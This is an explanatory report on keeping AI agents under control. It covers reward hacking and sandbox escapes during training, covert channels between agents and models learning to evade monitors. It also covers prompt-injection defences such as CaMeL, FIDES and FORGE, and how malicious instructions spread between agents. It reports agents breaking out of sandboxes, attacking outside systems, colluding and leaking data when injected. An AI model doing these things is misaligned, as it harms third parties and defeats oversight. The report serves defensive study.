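The verifier can test the claim that the networks differ without solving the problem itself. If they do differ, a capable prover always answers correctly. If they are the same, the redrawn diagram could have come from either, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. After ten rounds, the probability that a false claim passes all ten is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand.

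Two properties make this a proof. **Completeness** means the verifier accepts a true claim with high probability if the prover is honest. **Soundness** means the verifier accepts a false claim only with low probability, whatever the prover does. In the example, the verifier never rejects a true claim and accepts a false one after k rounds with probability (1/2)^k.

A person designed that test for one mathematical problem, and nobody can write an equivalent test for a claim like "this maintenance plan is safe". In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025), Lewis Hammond (lead author of the 2025 survey) and Sam Adam-Day asked whether neural networks could learn suitable questions instead. They put several patterns of exchange into one mathematical framework: a single message from the prover, a debate between two provers, repeated questioning of one prover, and separate questioning of two.

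Hammond and Adam-Day ran experiments on two tasks. In a toy version of the diagram problem, a network that could not reliably compare the graphs itself questioned a more powerful one. In the other, a weaker language model questioned a stronger one about whether a computer program was correct. This questioning could make the weaker model more accurate than it was alone, but the gain depended on the protocol. Programming exercises have tests that settle the right answer afterwards and maintenance plans do not, so these experiments are far from showing that the method would work in a control room.

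A trained verifier also loses the strongest part of the original guarantee, which is soundness against every possible prover. Experiments can measure soundness only against provers that have already been trained, and a more capable prover may find an argument that none of them tried. In theory, questioning two provers separately is more powerful than questioning one, because the verifier can check their answers for contradictions. This works only if the provers cannot coordinate their answers, so this kind of training depends on isolation.

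Similar blind spots weaken these checks, too. Suppose three verifiers examine every maintenance plan, and each misses 30% of false claims. If their misses are independent, the probability that all three miss a given false claim is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%. If they are copies with identical blind spots, they all miss the same 30% of false claims.

Real verifiers will fall somewhere in between. Suppose every current model misses the same 10% of false claims, and each verifier independently misses 22% of the rest. Each one still misses about 30% overall, but the three together miss 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.22³, or about 11%. Adding more verifiers of this kind cannot bring the figure below 10%.

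More checks also block more good plans. If each verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims and one rejection is enough to stop a plan, three independent verifiers will stop 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of the plans that should go ahead.

### What a training run may reach

Developers of the most capable models now train them as agents that run code, use tools and sometimes work in groups. Nobody can be sure how a model will behave during training, so OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring at that stage and gives alignment more weight once the model is deployed. Most of the measures below followed the July break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents involving Anthropic's models.

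A training environment consists of a task, the tools for doing it and the program that grades the result. Some environments reward cheating, for example because the grader accepts a result that only looks finished. When a model exploits such a flaw, developers call it reward hacking. To see how much this matters, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that were open to it (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

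In simulations afterwards, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside infrastructure to complete its task. The same model before this training did so less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. This was an in-house test of one model, and another language model invented the results of every tool call, but the test supports the view that developers should inspect what they reward. When Anthropic checked its own environments in April, it flagged over 10% of those in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

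OpenAI first tried to reduce its training systems' connections to the internet, keeping some for measurement, logging and authentication services. It then had agents look for weaknesses in these services, and they found flaws that gave limited internet access in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. In September, an agent that should have been offline reached an outside chatbot during training, and OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models.

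Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the training restarted on 1 October without live internet access. Models now practise browsing on a large stored copy of web pages. Agents may also communicate only with other agents they have authorisation to contact, so the training protocol also governs how agents interact. OpenAI's testing agents nevertheless found a covert channel between agents that were supposed to be separate. The company says it has fixed the weaknesses and extended its monitoring to look for collaboration.

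*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who has doubts about going further and physically disconnecting data centres. He says research teams would then have to work at data centres around the world, and the extra security might not be worth it. OpenAI's stored copy of the web is a compromise that suits reading tasks, but a copied website can't respond as a live one would.

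A model that escapes a sandbox does more damage if it finds passwords or access keys. Anthropic asks outside testers to keep the keys for its models outside the test environment and to allow connections only to the model itself. It has also reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to the files that make up its models. Its internal services must now prove their identity to each other, and its computing clusters block outgoing traffic unless someone has allowed it.

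OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which quick detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the concern looks like a serious security violation, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

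Even when everyone meets the targets, an agent could continue for up to an hour, which is a long time for software. Anthropic's newer detector acts sooner, at least against attempts to escape a test environment. The detector blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Developers also have to avoid teaching the model to evade the monitor. If a model loses reward whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, it may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning in a fraction of its runs, and changed its systems to make this less likely. It also adjusted its new detector so that training would not reward evasion.

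Monitoring helps only where someone uses it. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation records, after the fact. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe.

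### When to stop a run

A stop condition is a rule, set in advance, for what will interrupt training and what has to happen before it resumes. In 2026, companies mostly decided to pause training as problems arose. The table lists the pauses that Anthropic and OpenAI described in August and the September pause that Engadget covered.

| 2026 | What the company stopped | What it did before resuming |
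|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after signs of reward hacking | Returned to an earlier copy and changed the environments |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month | Rebuilt the review process and re-certified every repaired environment |
| By mid-August | OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer | Strengthened its research environments and extended monitoring |
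| August | Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Added a detector, and kept some environments closed for manual review |
| Late September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | Cut off live internet access |

The February case is the most encouraging, because Anthropic noticed the problem early enough to remove it. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. Anthropic went back to a copy from three days earlier, which removed what the model had learned since. That would not have undone the effects if the model had already acted on an outside system.

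In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that a safety case for AI can yet be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power.

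The guidelines are still fairly concrete. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists a review of training data by agents and people, automatic graders that can't see the model's reasoning, and activity records that nobody can alter. Urgent alerts would automatically pause the affected run, which would close part of the one-hour gap. The guidelines also call for thresholds that block training if a model too often recognises that it is being tested. They cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of models inside or outside the company.

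Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, published in his newsletter thezvi, that the guidelines would be a very large improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, though perhaps not a sufficient one. The condition matters because a company that writes its own safety case also decides whether it is good enough.

Competition makes it harder for laboratories to pause. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report in Greek, OpenAI says that pausing put it at a disadvantage and that it could not tell whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and says the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

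### The government practices and the outsiders

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA), and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that "super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI, as a recent executive order requires.

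The ten voluntary practices deal with what the agencies call a control incident, in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's rules or security measures. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that developers should design their controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in them. Agents should get least-privilege access on single-use machines and connect only to addresses on a strict allowlist, through a monitored gateway.

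According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should have shutdown policies for unintended activity and for monitoring failures. A run should start or resume only if senior leaders accept the risk. Before restarting agents, staff should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. Developers should also define what each agent is permitted to do. They can plant canaries, decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches something outside its bounds.

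The main criticism so far is that the document overlooks the organisations that agents break into. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga makes this criticism in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* By his account, four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. The document is written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, but none of the victims he lists was doing so at the time. The document also excludes harm caused by attackers who give an agent malicious instructions, because it treats the agent's actions as instructed.

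His company sells security services, and the document does give outsiders some consideration by telling laboratories to notify those affected. But the article says that OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about a breach, and that Google took about four months to confirm one in May. Organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, so a grid operator that heard about an intrusion after four months might already have deleted the records it needed to trace what the agent had done.

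## Which resources can be limited, and how are the limits enforced?

Training can fail, so an operator also needs resource-access limits, which are enforced bounds on what an agent can use. The grid operator could set limits like these:

| Resource | Example of a limit | What can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Forecasters can read meter totals but not customers' names | The database |
| Tools | Only schedulers can call the tool that requests switching | The harness, or a gateway in front of the tool |
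| Credentials | A scheduler's access key works on one server for ten minutes | The service that issues keys and the server that checks them |
| Network destinations | A forecaster can reach the weather service and nothing else | A firewall |
| Money | A maintenance agent can spend $500 a day on parts | The bank or payment service |
| Computing power | An agent can use four processors | The operating system or cloud platform |
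| Running time | A job stops after 20 minutes | The operating system or cloud platform |
| Number of copies | A scheduler can start two helpers | The software that launches agents |

Limits are usually best enforced at the resource itself. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) discusses an agent that books flights. Its user could type a card number and a budget into the prompt and rely on the agent to stay within the budget. It is safer to leave the card with the booking service, which can refuse any payment above a set amount. The harness can also enforce limits, for instance by pausing for a person's approval, but an agent that can run its own code may reach a resource without going through the harness.

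### Why an instruction is not a limit

An instruction in a prompt may make a leak less likely, but it does not enforce a limit. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) compared instructions with enforcement in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They asked an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, to summarise an external document that contained malicious instructions. The agent's prompt told it not to leak data, but in all five trials it emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker. When separate software outside the model checked each action, no trial leaked anything, and the agent still completed a harmless version of the task every time.

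In a second experiment, which had no attacker, five agents assessed the side effects of drugs and needed a supervisor's approval before consulting a US government database. When only instructions restricted them, they made 40 unauthorised accesses in 15 trials. With enforcement, they made none. Their answers were correct in all 15 trials with or without enforcement. Enforcement increased the average trial time from 59 to 67 seconds, mainly because agents that were blocked had to get approval and try again.

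### Least privilege, tokens and zero trust

Least privilege means giving each agent only the access it currently needs. The idea predates AI agents, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder for it. It is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software, whose developer can list in advance the permissions it needs. A general-purpose agent may get a different task every hour, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that its permissions have to change with the task. A language model could write a new policy each time, but there is no guarantee that the policy would be tight enough.

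South and colleagues suggest starting with resources, which are easier to list than tasks. A user describes the limits in ordinary language, a model translates them into formal rules, and the user corrects and approves the rules. South and colleagues warn against asking for approval too often, because people start to approve requests without reading them. The grid operator has an easier job than most, since its forecasters do much the same work every day.

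Two common ways to record permissions are access lists and capability tokens. An access list is stored with the resource and names who may use it. For example, the meter database might have a list that lets forecasters read totals and gives maintenance agents no access. With capability tokens, the agent holds the permission itself. A token might allow its holder to read region 3's meter totals until 14:00, and the database checks only that the token is genuine and covers the request.

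Access lists make it easy to see who has access and to remove someone. Tokens are more convenient for short tasks, because an agent can pass a narrower token to a helper without anyone editing a central list. But anyone who steals a token can use it unless the system also requires proof of the holder's identity.

Short-lived credentials reduce the damage from theft. An intruder who steals a key that expires in ten minutes has at most ten minutes to use it, unless they can also renew it. *AI Identity* (2026) describes another precaution, keeping the real credentials in a vault and giving agents only a reference to them, so that an agent can use a password without holding it.

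Under zero trust, a server authenticates and authorises every request, including requests from inside the operator's own network. If the operator withdraws a scheduler's permission at 14:04, the scheduler's next request fails, even though an identical one succeeded a minute earlier. Zero trust does not help against a compromised scheduler whose permissions are still valid.

### Passing permissions on

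South and colleagues propose a way for a service to check whom an agent works for and what that person has allowed it to do. It uses three digital documents, or tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies the person.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token links the other two. The user signs it, and it states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how a service can find out whether the user has revoked it.

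South and colleagues propose extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which people already use to log in to one website through another or to let a calendar app read their airline bookings. They describe the design but do not test it.

*AI Identity* explains why existing protocols need extending. OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that permission passes only once, from one program to one server. But an agent may work overnight, when its user is away, and pass permission on to helpers it starts. Without changes to the protocols, developers tend to give the agent a permanent key with broad access, or let it reuse its user's token, in which case the records can't show whether the user or the agent acted. No widely deployed token yet carries a verifiable record of a whole chain of delegation.

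For each link in such a chain, a simple rule prevents permissions from growing. An agent receives at most the overlap between what its delegator holds and what the task needs:

P(agent) = P(delegator) ∩ N(task)

Suppose a scheduler can read forecasts for all eight regions and request switching, but cannot read weather records. It starts a helper to compare region 3's forecasts with those records. The helper receives only the access that the scheduler has and the task needs, which is region 3's forecasts. It cannot request switching, because the task does not require it, and it must get the weather records from someone who is allowed to share them.

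*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, also requires that delegated permissions never exceed the delegator's. It recommends time limits and lets operators cap the length of the delegation chain. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) applies the same rule to company policies, so a team can add restrictions to its department's rules but cannot remove any.

N(task) is harder to work out, because someone or something has to decide what the task needs. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark of whether permissions survive as work passes between agents, includes a defence in which a language model reads the user's request and writes a rule for every tool. Each rule states what the agent may do with the tool and whether it may do so now, only after approval, or never. If a rule is missing or garbled, the agent has to ask the user before using that tool. This check would not catch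 a well-formed rule that allows too much.

### The confused deputy

An agent can stay within its own permissions and still misuse them on another agent's behalf. Suppose a forecaster, which has no access to the switches, asks a scheduler to take line A out of service for a sensor test. The scheduler is allowed to request switching, so it passes the request on. The switching software receives a valid request from an authorised sender and disconnects the line, so the forecaster has bypassed its own access limit.

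Security engineers call the scheduler in this story a confused deputy, an agent with wide access that acts on a request from an agent with little access. An access list does not prevent the problem, because the switching software checks only the scheduler's permissions. If the scheduler instead forwarded the forecaster's token with the request, the software would refuse because that token does not cover the switches.

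This works if the scheduler can identify a request and its sender. A language model may also act on a sentence in a report that it was only supposed to summarise. That sentence comes with no token, so the software has to track where the text came from.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Enforcement also has to consider sequences of steps, because steps that are fine separately can leak a secret when combined. Palumbo and colleagues give the example of an agent that may read outside documents, read confidential files and send email. If an outside document contains instructions to send a confidential file to an attacker, the agent can leak the file using only steps it is allowed to take.

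CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), deals with this by planning the steps before the agent has read anything untrustworthy. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to summarise a supplier's latest notice and email the summary to the control room:

1. A privileged model reads the engineer's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the notice, has it summarised and emails the summary to the control room.
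2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the notice but does not show it to the privileged model.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notice and writes the summary.
4. The software labels the summary with its source and with who may read it. Anything made from the summary gets the same labels.
5. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a policy. It might block the email if the summary contains private data that the recipient may not see.

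If the notice contains an order to send grid plans to a stranger, the quarantined model may repeat the order in its summary, but it has no tool to carry it out, and the program has no step that sends the plans. The notice can still make the summary wrong and, if the program includes an "if" statement, affect which of the planned branches the software follows.

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging. In the attacked versions, tools return data containing malicious instructions. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) put CaMeL's completion rate at 67%, but the reference they give for it leads to a different paper.

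*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a much lower completion rate for CaMeL. In its tests, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks (30%), while SecureClaw's own system completed 59. The SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the comparison and had little reason to optimize a rival system. Together, the two figures suggest mainly that how much CaMeL reduces task completion depends heavily on the model and the setup.

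Some loss is inherent in the method because the privileged model has to write a program for data it has not seen. It needs to know the format in advance and struggles when the next step depends on what a document says. Planning ahead also gets harder as tasks get longer. AgentDojo plans contain about 5 tool calls on average, but *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports about 41 for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Running two models also adds delay. Tallam and Miller estimate that checking ten emails could take over ten seconds.

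### CaMeL with several agents

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested several CaMeL agents working together. One agent read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The first two followed their plans even though the database contained malicious text. But the coordinator included a summary of the data in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

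The third agent was a confused deputy because the agents had no way to pass the "untrusted" label from one to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more CaMeL agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, provided the agents can use one tool's output in a request to another.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into instructions and data. The receiving agent's privileged model sees only the instructions, and the software blocks the request if anything from a tool has got into them. They tested it on five models, with 949 attacks on each:

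- Without CaMeL, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average.
- With CaMeL on each agent separately, 0.2% succeeded.
- With multi-CaMeL, none did.

Most of the benefit therefore came from protecting the agents individually. Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against unprotected GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attacks stronger than those in the benchmark may still succeed against GPT-5.5.

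On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. Stronger models seem to lose less performance under the restrictions, which is encouraging, although 13 points is still a large loss for a control room.

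### FIDES and compiled policies

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which lets the agent plan one step at a time. Every piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was, and only people who could read every part may read it. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carl may read a crew's report, and Ben, Carl and Dina may read a map, then only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

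The software checks these labels before each tool call. It allows an important action only if trusted data led to it, and it lets the agent send information only to people who are allowed to read it. These rules alone would stop most work as soon as the agent read an outside document, so FIDES shows the planning model a placeholder instead of the untrusted data. The model can pass the placeholder to other tools, or have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents. The answer can be limited to yes or no, which leaves almost no room for a malicious instruction, though Costa and colleagues did not test this option.

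FORGE, a system by Palumbo and colleagues, lets operators write their own rules in a logical language. The earlier example becomes a single rule that blocks an action if it sends data outside and depends on both untrusted input and confidential data. FORGE records which messages, results and approvals could have influenced each action, even across several agents, and traces them back before the action runs.

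A language model can translate a written policy into such rules. People have to check the translation, because the model may leave out a condition. After that, ordinary software enforces the rules, usually in less than a millisecond per decision.

The table shows the AgentDojo results. Both teams used GPT-4o but set up and scored their tests differently, so the figures are best compared within each team's results.

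| Team | Agent | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues | Plain agent | 152 | 84% |
| | Plain agent with label checks | 0 | 42% |
| | FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Agent with repeated reminders of the user's request | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| | The same agent with FIDES's rules | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| | The same agent with FORGE's own rules | 0.9% | 62.5% |

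The completion rates for Costa and colleagues are simple averages of the four task areas, and their attack counts exclude cases they judged the benchmark had scored wrongly. They report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same label checks. Its completion rate is 34 percentage points lower than that of an unrestricted agent. Their test also favored FIDES in one respect, because they marked as untrusted exactly the data fields that the benchmark's attacks used, while a real operator would have to guess which fields to mark.

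FIDES was meant to block many of the tasks it failed. In banking, for instance, users often asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A scheduler does much the same when it changes its plans after reading a maintenance report.

FORGE's own rules do better because they apply to each action separately. An agent that has read an outside document can still make a payment if the user asked for it and the recipient came from an acceptable source. The comparison is a little unfair to FIDES because Palumbo and colleagues tested its rules with AgentDojo's standard agent instead of the FIDES planner. In their customer-service tests, enforcement raised success on airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5%, and the gains were in tasks where FORGE had blocked an action and given the agent the reason.

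FORGE guarantees only that agents follow its existing rules, and only for actions that pass through its checkpoints. It allows any combination that no rule forbids.

### Individual and pooled limits

Agents can each stay within their own quantity limits but together exceed the operator's reserve, a combination that is easy to miss. Suppose each of the three schedulers may shift up to 10 MW of load between regions without approval, and the operator keeps 20 MW in reserve to cover mistakes. If all three shift 10 MW at once, each stays within its limit, but the 30 MW total exceeds the reserve by 10 MW.

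Individual limits are safe only if they add up to no more than the reserve. With three schedulers sharing a 20 MW reserve, equal limits would be about 6.7 MW each. The schedulers would not need to coordinate, but one that required 10 MW on a quiet afternoon would need approval even while most of the reserve was unused.

A pooled limit restricts the total instead. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the amounts that the schedulers have shifted, the rule is:

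x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 20

The operator can also keep the individual limit of 10 MW, so that one faulty scheduler cannot use up the whole pool. Separate software tracks the pool with a counter that starts at 20 MW. The first two schedulers request 10 MW each, which brings the counter to zero. The software refuses the third scheduler's request, and that scheduler has to ask an engineer. This works even if the schedulers are colluding, because the software doesn't rely on what they report to each other.

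A pooled limit needs more coordination than an individual one:

- The software has to check the counter and reduce it in one indivisible step. Otherwise two schedulers could both see that 10 MW is left and both take it.
- The switching software must reject any shift without a reservation from the counter.
- The counter should return capacity to the pool only when meters confirm that a shift has ended. If reservations simply expired after an hour, the counter could give away capacity that was still in use.
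- The schedulers need a rule for when the counter is out of reach. The operator could give each one 5 MW of its own and leave 5 MW in the pool. Any scheduler could still reach 10 MW when the pool was full, and all three could keep working without the counter, but the total could never exceed 3 × 5 + 5 = 20 MW.

The limit also has to cover helpers. If each scheduler could start two helpers, each with its own 10 MW allowance, the nine agents could shift 90 MW in total. A helper's shifts should therefore count against both the pool and the allowance of the scheduler that started it.

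The same arithmetic applies to money, computing power and requests to an outside service. Limits are fairly easy to enforce on this grid, where one company owns all the schedulers and can run the counter. If three companies owned the schedulers, the companies would have to agree on who ran the counter and let that party see how much each of them was using.

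## How are agents isolated, and how is a failure stopped from spreading?

A limit on an agent's tools or money works only if the agent can't get round it, for example by reading another agent's access key from the memory of a computer they share. Isolation blocks such workarounds by running agents in separate computing environments. An agent that fails can still pass the fault to others through its messages and files, so the operator also needs ways to slow the spread, cut off the affected agents and, if necessary, stop the whole group.

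### Levels of isolation

The table runs from the weakest separation to the strongest.

| Level | What it keeps apart | What the agents still share |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The working memory of each running program | The operating system, and often files and network connections |
| Container | Each agent's files, programs and network connections as well | The kernel, which is the core of the operating system |
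| Virtual machine | Each agent's entire operating system | The physical computer and the software that divides it up |
| Separate hardware | Processors, memory and disks | The network between the computers |
| One-way link | Anything that would travel in the forbidden direction | Data that travels in the permitted direction |
| Physical disconnection | All network traffic | Staff, removable drives and software suppliers |

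FINOS's *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, guidance for financial firms, covers the first three levels. It recommends running each type of agent under its own user account and in its own container, with limits on processor time, memory and storage, and using separate virtual machines for critical agents in high-security settings. A flaw in the kernel can expose every container on a computer, but an intruder in a virtual machine also has to break through the software that separates the machines.

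A one-way link usually consists of a light transmitter on one side and a light receiver on the other, so the hardware cannot send anything back. The grid's control network could use one to pass meter readings to the forecasters. An intruder who took over a forecaster would then have no route back to the switches, but neither would the forecasts, so an engineer would have to type them in or the operator would have to open a second, tightly restricted channel. Physical disconnection is more awkward still, because somebody has to bring in the weather data on a drive, which can also carry a malicious file.

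A sandbox can use any of these levels, and its strength depends largely on which connections its designers leave open. OpenAI, for example, found that its testing agents had reached the internet through internal services. Storage can also connect agents, so FINOS recommends separate databases, caches, temporary files and encryption keys for each type of agent.

### Trusted execution environments

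Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list hardware-shielded memory as one means of containment. This is usually a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor. The processor encrypts the memory of a program running there so that the host computer's operating system and administrators can't read or alter it.

This would be useful if the grid operator ran a scheduler on a cloud company's computers. Before sending the scheduler any secrets, the operator could ask for proof of which code was running. The processor would compute a hash of the loaded code and sign it with a built-in key. The operator would then compare the hash with that of the version it had approved.

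The environment protects the code inside it from the host, but it does not protect anyone else from a misbehaving agent inside it. If a scheduler reads a malicious instruction in a report, the instruction arrives as data, so the approved code is still running and the hash still matches. The environment also hides the agent's memory from monitoring software on the host, so the operator has to monitor the agent inside the environment or at a gateway that the agent's messages pass through.

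### How a malicious instruction spreads

A language model can't reliably tell instructions from data, so an agent may follow a malicious instruction in a document and also repeat it in its own messages or files. The next agent to read them may do the same. Any level of isolation that allows messages also allows this spread, because the instruction travels inside a permitted message. Researchers call an agent that has adopted the instruction "infected".

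In an early simulation, Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) placed 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents in a simulated town where they talked in random pairs. A malicious instruction that began in one agent reached every agent in an average of 4.7 turns in a group of 10, and 6.3 turns in a group of 20. The outbreak soon died out when the instruction got no special priority in the agents' memories. In a separate test of agents working in a fixed sequence, attacks succeeded about 20% less often when each agent saw only part of the message history than when it saw all of it.

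*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents built on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that can read images. One malicious image given to one agent infected almost all of them within 27 to 31 rounds of paired conversation. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the population, so if every exchange passed the image on and no agent recovered, a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than a million.

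These agents talked constantly and had few defences. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) describes a simulation closer to an ordinary office. Its assistants had private memories and could not message each other, but their users exchanged files and asked the assistants to read and write them. The paper reports that in groups of 3 to 12, one malicious file infected an average of 38% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In groups of 30 that started with three such files, the attack reached 60% to 100% of the assistants, depending on the model and run.

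The main version of the attack depended on assistants being able to contact an outside service. By default, the software around them had no allowlist of permitted destinations to guard against this. The researchers tuned the attack separately for each model, which took 4,002 trial runs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. They conclude that stronger models make such attacks more expensive but may not prevent them.

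Failures can spread between agents through ordinary persuasion. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), agents spread goals and ideologies to each other through open argument, and the ideas persisted in files after the agents' working memory was cleared. The ideas did not spread to agents that had been warned about them. Such warnings are easy to give and worth including, but they are only instructions, which an agent may not follow.

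### When an outbreak dies out

A simple calculation shows what containment has to achieve. Let k be the number of other agents that an infected agent contacts before the operator quarantines it, and p the chance that each contact passes the instruction on. On average, one infected agent then infects

R = k × p

others. An outbreak tends to grow if R is above 1 and to die out if R is below 1. Suppose p is 0.3:

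- With 10 contacts, R = 10 × 0.3 = 3. One infected agent leads to 3 more, then 9, then 27.
- With 3 contacts, R = 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and each generation is on average slightly smaller than the last.

Even at an R of 0.9, the chance that at least one of the three contacts passes on the instruction is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. In a large population, an outbreak would infect 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 agents on average before it ended, counting the first.

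The number of contacts depends heavily on how soon quarantine begins. An agent that contacts 20 others an hour reaches three in nine minutes and ten in half an hour. People may not react that fast. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, the UK's AI Security Institute ended its test runs and isolated the machines within an hour of noticing unusual data transfers in July. That was quick for people, but an hour at this rate would mean 20 contacts and an R of 6.

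The formula assumes that every contact is with a different, uninfected agent, that p is the same each time, that all agents are about equally active, and that quarantine ends an agent's influence completely. The experiments break several of these assumptions. In the 30-agent runs of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, agents infected early on infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, but 53% of all infected agents infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. In one run, a single file kept infecting readers for 41 time steps and accounted for 22 of the 30 infections, and quarantining the agent that wrote it would not have stopped the file from infecting others.

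Gu and colleagues give a version for agents that can recover. In their model only the agent asking the questions can infect its partner, and each agent asks in half of its conversations. If β is the chance of transmission and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round, the infected share c changes at the rate

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

The outbreak dies out if β ≤ 2γ. Otherwise, the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With β at 0.3, the operator would have to clean at least 15% of infected agents every round to end the outbreak. Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defence that does this.

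### The shape of the network

Averages also don't show where in the network a fault begins. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted an outdated notice about a data source in groups of agents built with six popular toolkits. Some groups formed a chain, some a star with a supervisor at the centre, and some a mesh in which every agent received messages from all the others. In five of the six toolkits, every agent came to rely on the outdated notice, even in some groups that included a reviewer.

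The spread of an error depended most clearly on where it started in the two star-shaped groups. An error planted in the supervisor reached all the agents. When the error started in an ordinary worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in one toolkit and 15.9% in the other, because it could reach the other workers only if the supervisor adopted it.

Xie and colleagues derive a threshold for the early stage. An error grows if

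β × ρ > δ,

where β is now the chance that one sender's message leads a recipient to adopt the error, δ is the chance that an agent drops it in a given round, and ρ measures how densely the network is connected. If every agent hears from the same number of others, ρ is simply that number. Their best fit for the mesh was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. At those values an error would grow even if each agent heard from only one other, because agents so rarely dropped it unprompted. Thinning out the links would slow an error like this one but not stop it. The operator has to cut some links completely or check what passes through them.

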